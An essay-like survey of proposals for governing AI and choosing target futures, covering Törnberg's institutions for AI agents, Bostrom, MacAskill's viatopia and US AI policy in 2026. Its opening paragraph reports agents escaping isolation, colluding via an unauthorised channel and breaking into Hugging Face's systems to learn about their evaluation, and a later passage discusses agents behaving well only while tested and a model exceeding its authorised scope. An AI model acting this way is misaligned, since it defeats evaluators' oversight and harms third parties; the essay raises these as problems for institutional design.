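Agents that work together create further problems. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. They found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the evaluation. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, uses this incident to argue that aligning individual models isn't enough, because the same agents can behave very differently under different rules. The example is imperfect because agents that break out of isolation are hardly well aligned as individuals. But it shows that agents can develop shared habits that nobody designed, much like an ethos.

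Törnberg proposes seven principles for institutions made up of AI agents. They concern contributions to shared goods, accountable authority, separating functions, independent judgement, correcting mistakes, human direction and revising the rules. His main illustration is scientific publishing. Agents can write papers far faster than anyone can reliably check them, so he suggests that their operators should earn credits for reviews and spend them on submissions. If each paper needed three reviews and each review earned one credit, an operator who wanted to submit ten papers would first have to supply thirty reviews. Operators might review carelessly to earn credits, so someone would also have to check the reviews.

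Törnberg warns that rules designed for humans may not work for AI agents. A human reviewer cares about her reputation partly because she can't easily become someone else, but an operator can delete an agent with a bad record and start a new one. He therefore wants to hold an identifiable person or organisation responsible, and to leave people to set the goals and decide which risks are acceptable.

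He proposes giving matched populations of agents different institutions to find out which rules work. A city that wanted to compare shared tool sheds with rental shops would have to choose streets at random and wait for years. An experimenter could copy the same 1,000 agents into both arrangements and compare them within days, which would satisfy the like-with-like rule almost perfectly. However, a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistakes, so they are less informative than a thousand different people. The results also might not last, because the next model may respond to the same rules differently. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, stayed within its authorised scope less reliably than OpenAI required, so rules that had worked well with a more cautious model might have failed with it.

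### Is it wrong to reshape people to fit institutions?

If developers can train agents to suit an institution, a government may want to do the same to its citizens. Sand mentions that the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have suggested drugs to make people more empathetic and more willing to help distant strangers.

The obvious objection is that institutions should serve people, so if people don't fit an institution, we should usually change the institution. If workers complain about noise, a factory owner should not give them a pill that stops them from minding it. Governments also have a grim history of trying to improve their populations. Sand records that Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, supported eugenic measures that included coercive sterilisation.

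But a society cannot avoid shaping people. Parents teach their children to share, and schools teach them to wait their turn. Edelman and colleagues distinguish a change of values that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by outside pressure or manipulation. This explains why it is acceptable to persuade a friend to be more generous, but not to put a drug in her tea. Since a successful drug might also make her glad she had taken it, her approval should come from her judgement before the change, or from reflection that the drug has not distorted. Taking an empathy pill would pass this test if an adult understood it, chose it and could stop taking it. Young children cannot consent in advance to a pill or to an upbringing, which is a reason to leave them able to question both later.

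Part of this objection does not apply to AI systems, because an agent has no values for developers to override before its first training. Retraining does change existing dispositions, but it can wrong an agent only if the agent has interests of its own. If an agent might have such interests, developers would need a better justification for retraining it than convenience.

The danger to other people remains in either case. A government that wants 500 human tax inspectors to harass its opponents needs most of them to cooperate, and some may refuse or tell a newspaper. If the government replaces them with agents trained to obey every order, this check on its power disappears. Agents trained to follow the law might refuse to harass opponents, but they might also misunderstand a lawful order and refuse it. Developers therefore have to decide which rules an agent should obey when rules conflict,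 and who can correct its mistakes. Training an agent to be more compliant does not answer these questions, which are about institutions.

### Simulated utopias

People could perhaps test a new institution before living under it. *Artificial Utopia* (Oswald, 2025) proposes using computer simulations to study radical forms of democracy. Its examples are citizen assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss political issues, and democratic firms such as worker cooperatives. A simulation might select artificial citizens, present them with an issue and let them reach a decision. Most real assemblies only give advice, but a simulated one could have executive power. Democratic firms could compete with conventional ones in the same artificial economy.

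Oswald chose these institutions partly because real examples exist, including Mondragon, a large Spanish group of cooperatives. Researchers can compare their simulations with these examples, which they couldn't do for an entirely new kind of society. He also wants them to study the transition from the present, a subject he thinks earlier work has neglected. This could be valuable because a cooperative that would do well in an economy of cooperatives might go bankrupt while it was still the only one.

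A simulation is best at showing what a proposal depends on. A researcher might find that a simulated cooperative of 200 workers survives if no more than 60 of them shirk, but collapses if more do. Its supporters would then need evidence that no more than 60 real workers would shirk. The simulation can't provide that evidence, because the researcher chose the number of shirkers or the assumptions that produced it. Oswald acknowledges that simulations still have serious limits in representing human thought. Language models may make simulated people more lifelike, but they learn mostly from texts by people who live under existing institutions, so they may be a poor guide to how people would behave after a lifetime in a very different society.

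Simulation is more promising for institutions made up of AI agents, because researchers can test the same systems that would do the work. But agents may behave differently during a test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to learn about their evaluation, and an agent that knew what the evaluators rewarded could follow every rule until the test ended. A successful simulation may justify a small trial with real tasks, limited powers and people who can stop it, but it would not justify putting the agents in charge of a tax office.

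## Which target futures have been proposed for a world with advanced AI?

Some writers describe the society they hope advanced AI will make possible, and they usually idealise what people can do or feel. Others describe only a good way for people to choose a society, and they usually idealise how people make decisions.

### Two visions of the destination

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes one target future in *Deep Utopia* (2024). In what he calls a solved world, technology is about as advanced as it can get, people govern themselves well, and machines do every job better than humans. Bostrom asks what would still be worth doing there, and doesn't try to forecast this world or plan a route to it. Retired people today often garden or look after their grandchildren, but a machine in a solved world could grow better tomatoes and might be better at calming a baby. Bostrom thinks a good deal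 would remain, including pleasure, rich experiences, activities people value for their own sake, goals they set themselves, as in a game, and ties to other people and to traditions. For example, a woman who promised her grandmother that she would keep singing the family's songs would still have to sing them herself.

Bostrom's world is close to a full utopia, since he assumes good government and great technological control over human minds and bodies. He deliberately assumes away arguably the hardest problems, such as who owns the machines and how everyone gets a share of what they produce, to ask whether people would have anything to live for once those problems were gone. This purpose justifies the thought experiment, but a government that adopted his world as its target would still have to work out the institutions for itself.

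Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI and the long-term future, thinks detailed utopias are usually too small. Most show people much like us in familiar surroundings, with better politics and fewer illnesses. In a comparison he borrows from Bostrom, apes debating whether to evolve into humans would have expected plenty of bananas and missed nearly everything else. Carlsmith is more sympathetic to what he calls sublime utopias, which emphasise how far the future could exceed our understanding. But it is hard to care about a future nobody can understand, so he starts from the best moments in people's lives and imagines minds that could go much further in the same direction.

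These moments show that life can be at least as good as the best hour anyone has had. They are much weaker evidence that it could be far better, because more of a good thing may not keep improving life at the same rate. Carlsmith accepts that he would be wrong if human values turned out not to allow for lives that much better. He thinks a wiser and safer society than ours should work out the details of his utopia, and that our task is to keep it possible. This is sensible, but it means that his utopia helps us choose between two policies only if one of them might permanently prevent such a future.

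### A framework for many utopias

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick doubts that one kind of society could suit everyone. He lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Henry Ford, and asks whether the same kind of life could be best for all of them. His framework therefore idealises only the relations between communities, and people within a community may be as selfish as they are now.

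Children pose a problem for this framework. A girl who grows up in a commune that doesn't teach reading may be free to leave at eighteen, but she will find it hard to live anywhere else. Nozick's defenders can add a requirement that every community give its children a basic education and tell them about other ways of life. This seems right, but each such requirement makes the framework less neutral, and a sect that forbids outside knowledge could not take part.

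In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports some evidence that people like Nozick's kind of utopia. He asked several hundred people to rate descriptions of utopias, and none averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. The highest-rated one resembled Nozick's, with people free to do anything that didn't interfere with someone else's life. This surprised Karnofsky, because his respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left. A utopia that relied on government was rated very poorly.

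But the poll is weak evidence about institutions. In the winning description, everyone also had strong friendships, felt fulfilled and could afford whatever they wanted, so we can't tell how much of its appeal came from the freedom. A low rating also doesn't show that a society would be bad to live in. Karnofsky points out that an accurate description of today's world might have horrified most people a thousand years ago.

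Karnofsky thinks that utopias sound bad partly because of how people describe them. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, people work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, games and sport. He finds almost every sentence of a summary of the book attractive, but the summary as a whole makes him picture forced smiles. Detailed utopias tend to sound dull, because they contain no conflict, and uniform, because an author can't describe thousands of different lives. They also sound alien. An author who mentions only freedom and choice avoids these problems but gives readers little to picture.

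People agree much more about individual improvements. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of discrimination by race or gender all scored at least 4.5. This fits Popper's view that people agree about evils more easily than about ideals. But the respondents did not have to say what they would give up to end hunger, and much of the disagreement is about such trade-offs.

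Karnofsky also offers a version of Nozick's framework that depends on very advanced technology. Everyone starts in a waiting room with four doors. One leads to a world like ours without its most obvious evils, another to a life of constant pleasure, and the other two to worlds in between. Anyone can add a door. People also choose how they will reconsider. For example, a woman could choose to forget the waiting room and return to it after ten years, when she could go back to her life or try another door. This solves the problem of exit better than Nozick does, because even someone who has forgotten that she can leave gets a chance to do so. But she relies completely on whoever runs the waiting room to let her out.

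### Protopia and the long reflection

The technology writer Kevin Kelly called a society that keeps getting slightly better without heading for a final state a "protopia". The philosopher William MacAskill equates protopia with Karl Popper's piecemeal engineering in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. On both views, people should find the most urgent problems and solve them one by one.

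Protopia idealises less than any other proposal here, because it starts from people and institutions as they are. Karnofsky finds this approach more reliable than designing a utopia and arguing about it. He says many modern customs would shock someone from 300 years ago, but that she might feel fine about them if she had lived through the changes one at a time. This is a good reason not to trust our first reaction to an unfamiliar society. But people can also get used to bad changes, so a step that felt acceptable wasn't necessarily an improvement.

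The word "protopia" has a second meaning. In an interview in Salon (2023), a member of a collective called Protopia Futures says that utopias and dystopias both distract people from present oppression. The group wants to replace them with shared visions of a future that people could say yes to. Kelly's protopia doesn't require such a vision, so someone who says she favours protopia may be for or against having a target.

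In earlier work, MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend perhaps many generations working out what the best society would be. Their proposal leaves open what society should result, but it idealises the period of reflection. Nobody could start a ruinous war or seize a distant planet during that time, and people would have to discuss the good life seriously enough to learn something.

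Keeping the world safe for that long may take a lot of power. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, warns that preventing extreme risks from new technology may require central control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. Whoever had that power could end the reflection whenever they disliked its direction. A defender can answer that people need to postpone only irreversible decisions, and could still cure diseases and change their governments. This makes the reflection easier to accept, but someone still has to judge which decisions are irreversible and stop people who want to make them anyway.

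### The arithmetic of a better future

MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that most of the value humanity stands to lose could be lost without any catastrophe, which could justify waiting generations to choose the right future. He multiplies the chance that humanity survives this century by the value of the future if it does, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 100. Permanent takeover by AI systems that don't share human values doesn't count as survival. He thinks the chance of survival is above 80 per cent, but that the future would on average be worth less than 10 if humanity survives.

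With exactly these figures, the future has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Making survival certain would raise this to 10, and so would raising the value of a surviving future from 10 to 12.5, since 0.8 × 12.5 = 10. Raising that value to 100 would bring the expected value to 80, a gain of 72 instead of 2.

The first three rows of the table use MacAskill's figures. The last two use higher values for the future.

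| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival | Gain from making surviving futures worth 100 | Ratio of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 60 | 12 | 32 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 90 | 18 | 8 | 0.4 |

Improving the future offers the larger gain whenever the percentage chance of survival is higher than the value of the future if we survive. We therefore learn little from the calculation until we know whether that value is closer to 10 or to 90.

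It also compares complete solutions, which nobody has. If a billion dollars could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point but the value of the future by only 0.05 points, the money would do more good if spent on survival (0.1 versus 0.04). MacAskill thinks the best argument against his view is doubt about whether anyone can improve the long-run future, so he says only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

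### Is a near-best future a narrow target?

MacAskill's low estimate rests largely on *No Easy Eutopia*, a part of the series that he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. They define a best feasible future as one that only about one in 10,000 possible futures would surpass, so the definition depends on likelihood, unlike that of a best feasible state. A near-best future has at least 90 per cent of the value of a best feasible one, and a mostly-great future has at least half.

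Moorhouse and MacAskill test a view they call easygoing liberalism, which holds that wealth and freedom are enough for a mostly-great future. They describe a world of a hundred billion happy people who can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. They say even this world could fall far short of a mostly-great future, and its inhabitants might never notice.

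There may be no safe target for a world with advanced AI that every reasonable moral view would accept. For example, such a world might contain vast numbers of digital beings, meaning minds that run on computers. If people own them as they own software today, the world may be full of slaves. If digital beings get the vote instead, they may soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important. A civilisation could also fill its planets with minds that feel constant bliss but do nothing else. This might be ideal if only experience matters, but if friendship and knowledge matter too, it would lose nearly all the value the civilisation could have achieved.

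History gives some support to this worry. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that accepted practices like slavery or the subjugation of women, and even many of the victims didn't see these as wrong. Animal farming may be a similar mistake today. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that many moral views, from conservative religion to socialism, imply that the present world is deeply flawed, though they disagree about how.

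To explain how one flaw could ruin so much, they suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their sum. Suppose a society scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six such factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. If there are five factors and each is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, the average product is about 0.03, and one future in a thousand reaches 0.48.

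This depends heavily on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital beings well would probably also make better decisions about space and population. If we count one future in a thousand as the best feasible, between 1 and 2 per cent of futures are at least half as good as the best when the five factors are independent, and about 13 per cent are when all five always have the same value. The truth is presumably in between. Even 13 per cent is a fairly small share, so this objection weakens the claim but does not refute it. Someone who thinks great happiness can compensate for a lack of diversity has some reason to add the factors instead of multiplying them, which would make the share much larger.

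Another objection is to Moorhouse and MacAskill's use of gambles to define value. On their definition, a future is worth less than half as much as a near-best one if a coin toss between the near-best future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. They admit that this makes their claim less obvious, because it implies that we should hope for a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction rather than the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. Most people would be appalled by this. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that we can think a gamble better without thinking it right to impose it on anyone. But people who reject the gamble may simply think that the happy, free world is worth more than 60 per cent as much as a near-best future, and defenders of a theory that values it less need to explain why.

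Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a very good future is a narrow target, mainly because of size. On some views, a future with twice as many flourishing people is about twice as good, so a society that stayed in our solar system would lose almost all the value available in the galaxy. This won't persuade people who care mainly about how well people live rather than how many there are. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that many views that cap value are just as demanding in practice. They also grant that they consider only views that can rank every pair of futures. If many good futures can't be ranked against each other, as Gilabert and Zanitelli allow for societies, there may be no narrow target.

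The claims that we have almost no idea what the best futures look like and that most futures are far worse are also compatible, though they may seem to conflict. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe still knows that most combinations are wrong. How likely people are to find one of the best futures is a harder question, and the answer depends on how they look for it.

### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, an intermediate stage in which society has not reached a near-best future but is on track for one, even if nobody yet knows what that future will look like. Similarly, lost hikers can climb a hill to get a better view, and a teenager with no career in mind can get an education that keeps her options open.

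An essay published by Forethought argues against two alternatives to its own proposal, utopianism and protopianism. It argues that utopians are overconfident, since philosophers and novelists since Plato have described perfect societies that now look dreadful, and our descendants will probably think the same of ours. It also argues that protopians, who aim for gradual improvement, have no way to set priorities. If companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, many enormous problems may arrive together. Governments might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser and more secure first. Someone who looks only for the most urgent problem might choose the cures and lose something more important later.

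His positive proposal starts from Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things like health and freedom of thought that a rational person wants whatever else she wants. MacAskill suggests that societies also have primary goods. He lists:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
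- a very low risk of catastrophe.

MacAskill adds some conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and public discussion should let better arguments win over time. Decisions should help people get what they value, and these arrangements should be hard to overturn. He calls the list provisional and leaves a concrete description to later essays. The long reflection is one way to meet these conditions, but he thinks there may be others.

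Readers of the essay have asked whether viatopia and protopia would ever recommend different actions, since protopians also want to prevent wars and catastrophes. MacAskill's example of speeding up or slowing down AI doesn't settle the question, because a protopian could call catastrophic risk the most urgent problem. Ownership of other star systems is a better example. Unclear ownership rules harm nobody today, so the issue would hardly appear on a list of urgent problems. But if the first settlers could permanently claim nearly everything, it would be important to agree on rules before they left.

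Some readers also wondered why markets could not serve as viatopia, if governments broke up monopolies and taxed pollution and similar harms. Markets let people pursue many goals without agreeing on any of them. However, an efficient market guarantees only that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off, which can be true while billions are poor. This version of viatopia would therefore also need redistribution, and people would have to agree on how much.

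There is also reason to doubt that all societal primary goods are neutral between ways of life. Critics of Rawls objected that money is much less useful to a monk than to a banker. Similarly, a community that wants to farm with horses and keep its children away from machines has little use for technological capability. MacAskill notes that some religious and conservative views expect technology to destroy virtuous ways of life. A defender could reply that such a community still benefits from medicine and from not being invaded. This holds for some of the goods on the list, especially a low risk of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that all of them are neutral.

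### Does viatopia escape ideal theory?

MacAskill idealises the process that leads to the final society rather than the society itself. A society is a viatopia only if it is on track for a near-best future, so by definition a viatopia can't be heading for a bad one. Evidence is needed to show whether the conditions he lists would put a society on track.

The most demanding condition is that better arguments should win. Suppose a company owns a billion digital workers and philosophers find a convincing argument that these workers are people with rights. For the argument to win, the company has to give up most of its wealth or lose a political fight. Many citizens who benefit from the workers would also rather not believe it. MacAskill mentions that biased training of AI advisers could help persuade people that digital beings are mere tools. The condition therefore requires a shared ethos as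 well as good rules of debate, because enough people must care about the truth even when it is against their interests.

MacAskill arguably doesn't take such people for granted, because his conditions include cultivating the motivation to reflect. But this relies on a prediction about how institutions will affect people, much like Rawls's prediction that citizens with a just upbringing will want to do their part. Viatopia is therefore a partly ideal state, because it has excellent institutions and requires people to be somewhat better than they are now, at least in how they argue.

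A harder task also involves more idealisation. If a near-best future is a narrow target, a society needs to get many questions right to reach it. Suppose there are ten questions and the society has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all ten right is then only about 35 per cent. If it also finds and corrects four out of five mistakes before they become permanent, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. This is a strong argument for keeping options open, but only if people who notice a mistake can get the others to correct it.

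Meeting only some of viatopia's conditions could be worse than meeting none. A world that kept every option open but couldn't coordinate would also leave a coup possible. A world that made its institutions very stable before the quality of its debates improved might preserve its prejudices for centuries. Because these conditions interact, the theorem of the second best applies to viatopia as much as to utopia, and reformers can't assume that each condition they meet brings them closer to a good future.

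Moving the idealisation is still worthwhile because people can observe whether public debates change minds or governments reverse bad decisions, but not what the best society of the distant future would be. If viatopia is the wrong aim, we are therefore likely to find out sooner.

### Should AI governance start from ideals?

In 2018, Dafoe named this kind of work "AI ideal governance", which asks what people would build if they could cooperate well enough. He treated it as one of three parts of research on governing AI, alongside the technical possibilities and the politics of competition between states and companies. It was the least developed of the three at the time. He thought an attractive shared vision would help rivals cooperate and give them a goal to work towards.

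Dafoe assumes an unusual degree of cooperation, but his ideal must still appeal to powerful states and companies and resist takeover by a dictator or an oppressive majority. He also wants to make some commitments early, while nobody knows who will profit from them. Ten companies that each have a one-in-ten chance of earning a trillion dollars might all agree to share most of it, but a company that already had the money would be much less willing.

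Some critics object that ideals are dangerous because they force one way of life on everybody or make people too willing to sacrifice the present. Defenders of AI ideal governance reply that a plan for institutions can leave people's private lives alone, and they cite Karnofsky's poll as a sign that free societies are the more popular utopias. They add that people can revise an ideal when they find a better one. Another objection is that distant ideals discourage people. Some people find them inspiring, so the effect probably depends on temperament.

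The third objection is that ideals don't help anyone decide what to do, but the defenders give an example in which they do. A country that wants machines to take over only dull work should encourage AI that helps people do their jobs. If it wants to end work altogether, it needs some way to give everyone an income. This example is convincing, but a government could choose between these two modest goals without describing the best possible society. MacAskill suggests a more ambitious use of ideals in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He would start from a future after AGI that we feel really good about, and work backwards to find the ways we could miss it. This is a useful way to find dangers, provided that people start from several different futures, since a single one would reveal only the threats to itself.

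Researchers studying AI systems already in use had a different complaint about ideals. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argued that most technical work on fairness was small-scale ideal theory. In that work, researchers would imagine a fair world, such as one where a person's race made no difference to a bank's decision, write a formula to measure how far an algorithm departed from it, and adjust the algorithm to reduce the gap.

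Fazelpour and Lipton found three faults in this. First, it overlooks some injustices. A judge who refuses parole to everyone treats all groups equally, so comparing groups reveals nothing wrong, even though many prisoners have been denied a proper hearing. It can also lead to the wrong remedy, since ignoring race today might block attempts to repair the effects of past discrimination. Finally, it doesn't settle who should act when other people neglect their duties. They preferred to follow Elizabeth Anderson in treating an ideal as a hypothesis about how to solve a problem, and giving it up if it doesn't work. Daniel Estrada took up the argument the same year in *Ideal Theory in AI Ethics*, asking what about the research community drew it to ideal theory.

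These criticisms were valid for many fairness formulas of the time, but they don't apply equally to every target future. The criticism about reducing a measured gap doesn't apply to someone who uses viatopia to identify irreversible decisions. The criticism about neglected duties does apply, because MacAskill's list of conditions doesn't specify who should bring them about.

Later work has shifted towards what people can actually do. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) draws on Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge a society by what its members are able to do and be. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) follow Sen in distinguishing rules and institutions (*niti*) from what they deliver to people (*nyaya*). They read 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. Through the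 state's rules, officials knew which AI systems they were running. The state also told its agencies to notify people whom AI might affect, but it did so in a document that expressly created no enforceable rights, so a resident who lost a benefit because of an algorithm could not use that document to demand an explanation.

Gaikwad and colleagues can't yet observe how people's lives turn out under such policies, so they check whether a person can learn that AI influenced a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. This means they are again assessing institutions rather than outcomes, since a complaints office may exist and still reject every complaint. But a resident or a legislator can answer their questions now, and the same questions would suit viatopia. A plan for public deliberation should specify who can challenge a decision and who has to correct it, including when a digital worker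 challenges the decision that she has no rights.

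## How should rival arrangements for governing AGI be compared?

MacAskill's conditions for viatopia do not specify who should build AGI, who should own it or who could stop it. Several writers have proposed answers, but these are easy to compare unfairly, for instance by setting a harmonious international laboratory beside a company whose owners care only about money. Nick Bostrom's proposal is a good test case because he defends it as better than its realistic rivals, not as the best arrangement imaginable.

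### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI, investors anywhere in the world can buy shares in them, and a government sets the rules. The model has five features:

- People, funds and governments in many countries own shares.
- Legal and practical safeguards make it hard for any government to seize the company or its profits.
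- The company has stronger internal oversight than an ordinary large firm, with a board that meets more often and has its own means of checking what the company does.
- The company works within a government framework for responsible AI, or in partnership with the government.
- States add international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

Bostrom takes no side on whether one company or several should develop AGI. A single company, which the government might help by hindering its competitors, could slow down and test its systems. Several companies would limit each other's power, but one that stopped to add safeguards could lose the race to a less careful rival.

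Shareholders' votes need not be proportional to their share of the profits. In Bostrom's example, shares come in classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued a billion one-vote shares and a million 1,000-vote shares, holders of the 1,000-vote shares would have half the votes but only about 0.1 per cent of the profits. Ideally, Bostrom would spread both votes and profits widely.

The safeguards against seizure are the most unusual part. The United States could promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it. The company could also put data centres abroad and give several countries cryptographic keys to them. Suppose nine countries have keys, and the data centres run only while at least four of those countries keep sending a signed message. Shutting the data centres down would then take six countries acting together.

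Bostrom wants to build on property law because people have tested it for centuries, unlike a new body designed for AGI. He also expects politicians and business leaders who own shares to defend the AGI company's independence, and hopes that rival countries will race less hard if they can invest in the leader. The model is for the period before superintelligence. After that, he thinks people may need to rethink government altogether.

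### The arrangement of late 2026

In June 2025, Bostrom thought the status quo already approximated his model. Anyone could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, though a few people controlled both, and large investors from friendly countries could probably negotiate stakes in private AI companies. He concluded that we should move closer to the model, or at least resist steps away from it, such as nationalisation.

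Ownership has since moved in his direction. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, when OpenAI was still private. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, which also develops AI, had raised in June. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were to invest a further $26 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) reports that small investors could expect up to 20 per cent of the shares on public offer.

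Voting power has spread much less. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10 per cent of the company, but a special class of shares gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A separate trust limits their control because it can elect or remove a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means it has pledged to balance its shareholders' interests with the public good. Both arrangements resemble Bostrom's third feature, although nobody yet knows how they will hold up under pressure from the stock market.

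The US government's framework is mostly voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models (the most capable ones) before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In August, officials met the leading companies to clear up confusion about the rules. But the government has kept the rules private, which has annoyed smaller developers, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). People who aren't allowed to read the rules, such as an investor in Jakarta, can hardly judge the framework.

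On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Under it, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the results (The National Law Review, *Trump's AI Accord*). The accord imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and sets no detailed standards for the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has a stake in the answer, but the question is fair because a company that chooses and pays its auditor could choose a lenient one.

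CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then. Trump had already created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports who will lead it, and its first report is due within 120 days of the October announcement.

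The US Congress may pass binding AI safety rules. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and promised to investigate AI companies, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form their AI policy would take. A Congress willing to pass safety rules may also be willing to pass the special taxes that Bostrom wants to exclude.

By the end of 2026, the United States had wider share ownership and a voluntary version of corporate and government oversight. The accord did not protect foreign investors from seizure, and no other country signed it. Bostrom's description of the status quo is therefore about right on ownership but too favorable on the rest.

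His advice to move closer to the model is also open to an objection from the theorem of the second best. Suppose that, before passing any enforceable safety rules, a government promised never to nationalise an AI company. It would have added one of the five features but given up its strongest threat against a reckless company. The order in which the features are added therefore matters, and investor protection should probably not come first.

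### Three rivals

Some Americans want a national "Manhattan Project for AGI", which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the United States. Bostrom measures the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and 0.96 for a national project in which every American had an equal stake.

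This result depends on the measure. In the national project, the luckiest 1 per cent of humanity would hold about 24 per cent of the stakes. The richest 1 per cent own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger fraction of its shares, so the national project is more equal by this measure. The result also depends on treating votes like profits. If a company's founders held half the votes, and everyone else held the other half in proportion to the shares they hold today, the Gini coefficient for votes would be between 0.95 and 0.96, almost exactly the same as for the national project.

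But Bostrom is generous to the national project when he assumes equal stakes. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman did not know of it until after President Roosevelt's death. Open investment also spreads profits across many countries, each of which can tax its residents' dividends. It therefore still looks better for sharing the benefits, but it has no clear lead in sharing control.

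Bostrom's other main argument against a national project is that, in his model, both the company and the government can veto a dangerous system. Suppose each would wrongly approve such a system 30% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve it 9% of the time. But if both were desperate to beat China, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second veto would add little. The voluntary accord doesn't give the government a veto, so the government would have to rely on other powers to stop a dangerous system.

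CERN, the European physics laboratory, is the model for a joint international project. Bostrom grants that a "CERN for AGI" could be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to other powers. But it would need a lot of public money, and it might develop AI more slowly than companies do. It would also have to keep secrets while employing people from all over the world, which fundamental physics doesn't require.

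Intelsat is closer to Bostrom's own model. This Washington-based treaty organisation built a worldwide satellite network. Member states held shares and votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the system and their use of it, though one of its two chambers gave every country one vote. Bostrom admits that some governments might find an "Intelsat for AGI" more legitimate than a foreign company, and that it might spare them American taxes on their profits. He prefers open investment partly because private owners would have personal reasons to resist a seizure and because treaties take so long.

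How quickly an arrangement can be set up is decisive if AGI comes soon. If governments need six years to agree on a treaty and AGI arrives in three, the treaty body will have no role in developing it, while a company can sell shares within months. But Bostrom goes too far when he says that his model can be implemented immediately. Selling shares is the easier half of the model and can be done quickly, but reliable protection for investors who live in rival countries would probably also need new laws or treaties.

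### Ideal, actual and best feasible

Bostrom says he wants to compare realistic options, meaning those with some prospect of coming about, rather than a world in which all of humanity works together in perfect friendship. This is Gilabert's third comparison, between best feasible forms, but Bostrom doesn't always keep to it. He discusses inclusiveness using the fully developed form of his own model, in which anyone with savings can buy shares, but when he turns to practicality he stresses how close the model is to what already exists. A reader could easily conclude that the model offers both the inclusiveness of the ideal version and the practicality of the actual one, though no existing arrangement has both.

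He is more careful about the idea of a single worldwide project. He points out that if states ever became willing to close their own projects for a CERN for AGI, they might also be willing to close them for a company in which they could all invest. He concedes that they might not, since a joint laboratory may be easier to accept than an American company.

The table shows ratings for each of the four arrangements, in three forms, on inclusiveness, practicality and incentive compatibility (whether the people with power would go along with the arrangement). In the ideal form, everyone follows the rules and uses power well. The ratings are rough judgements, and only some of the reasons for them come from Bostrom.

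| | Ideal form | What has existed | Best feasible form |
|---|---|---|---|
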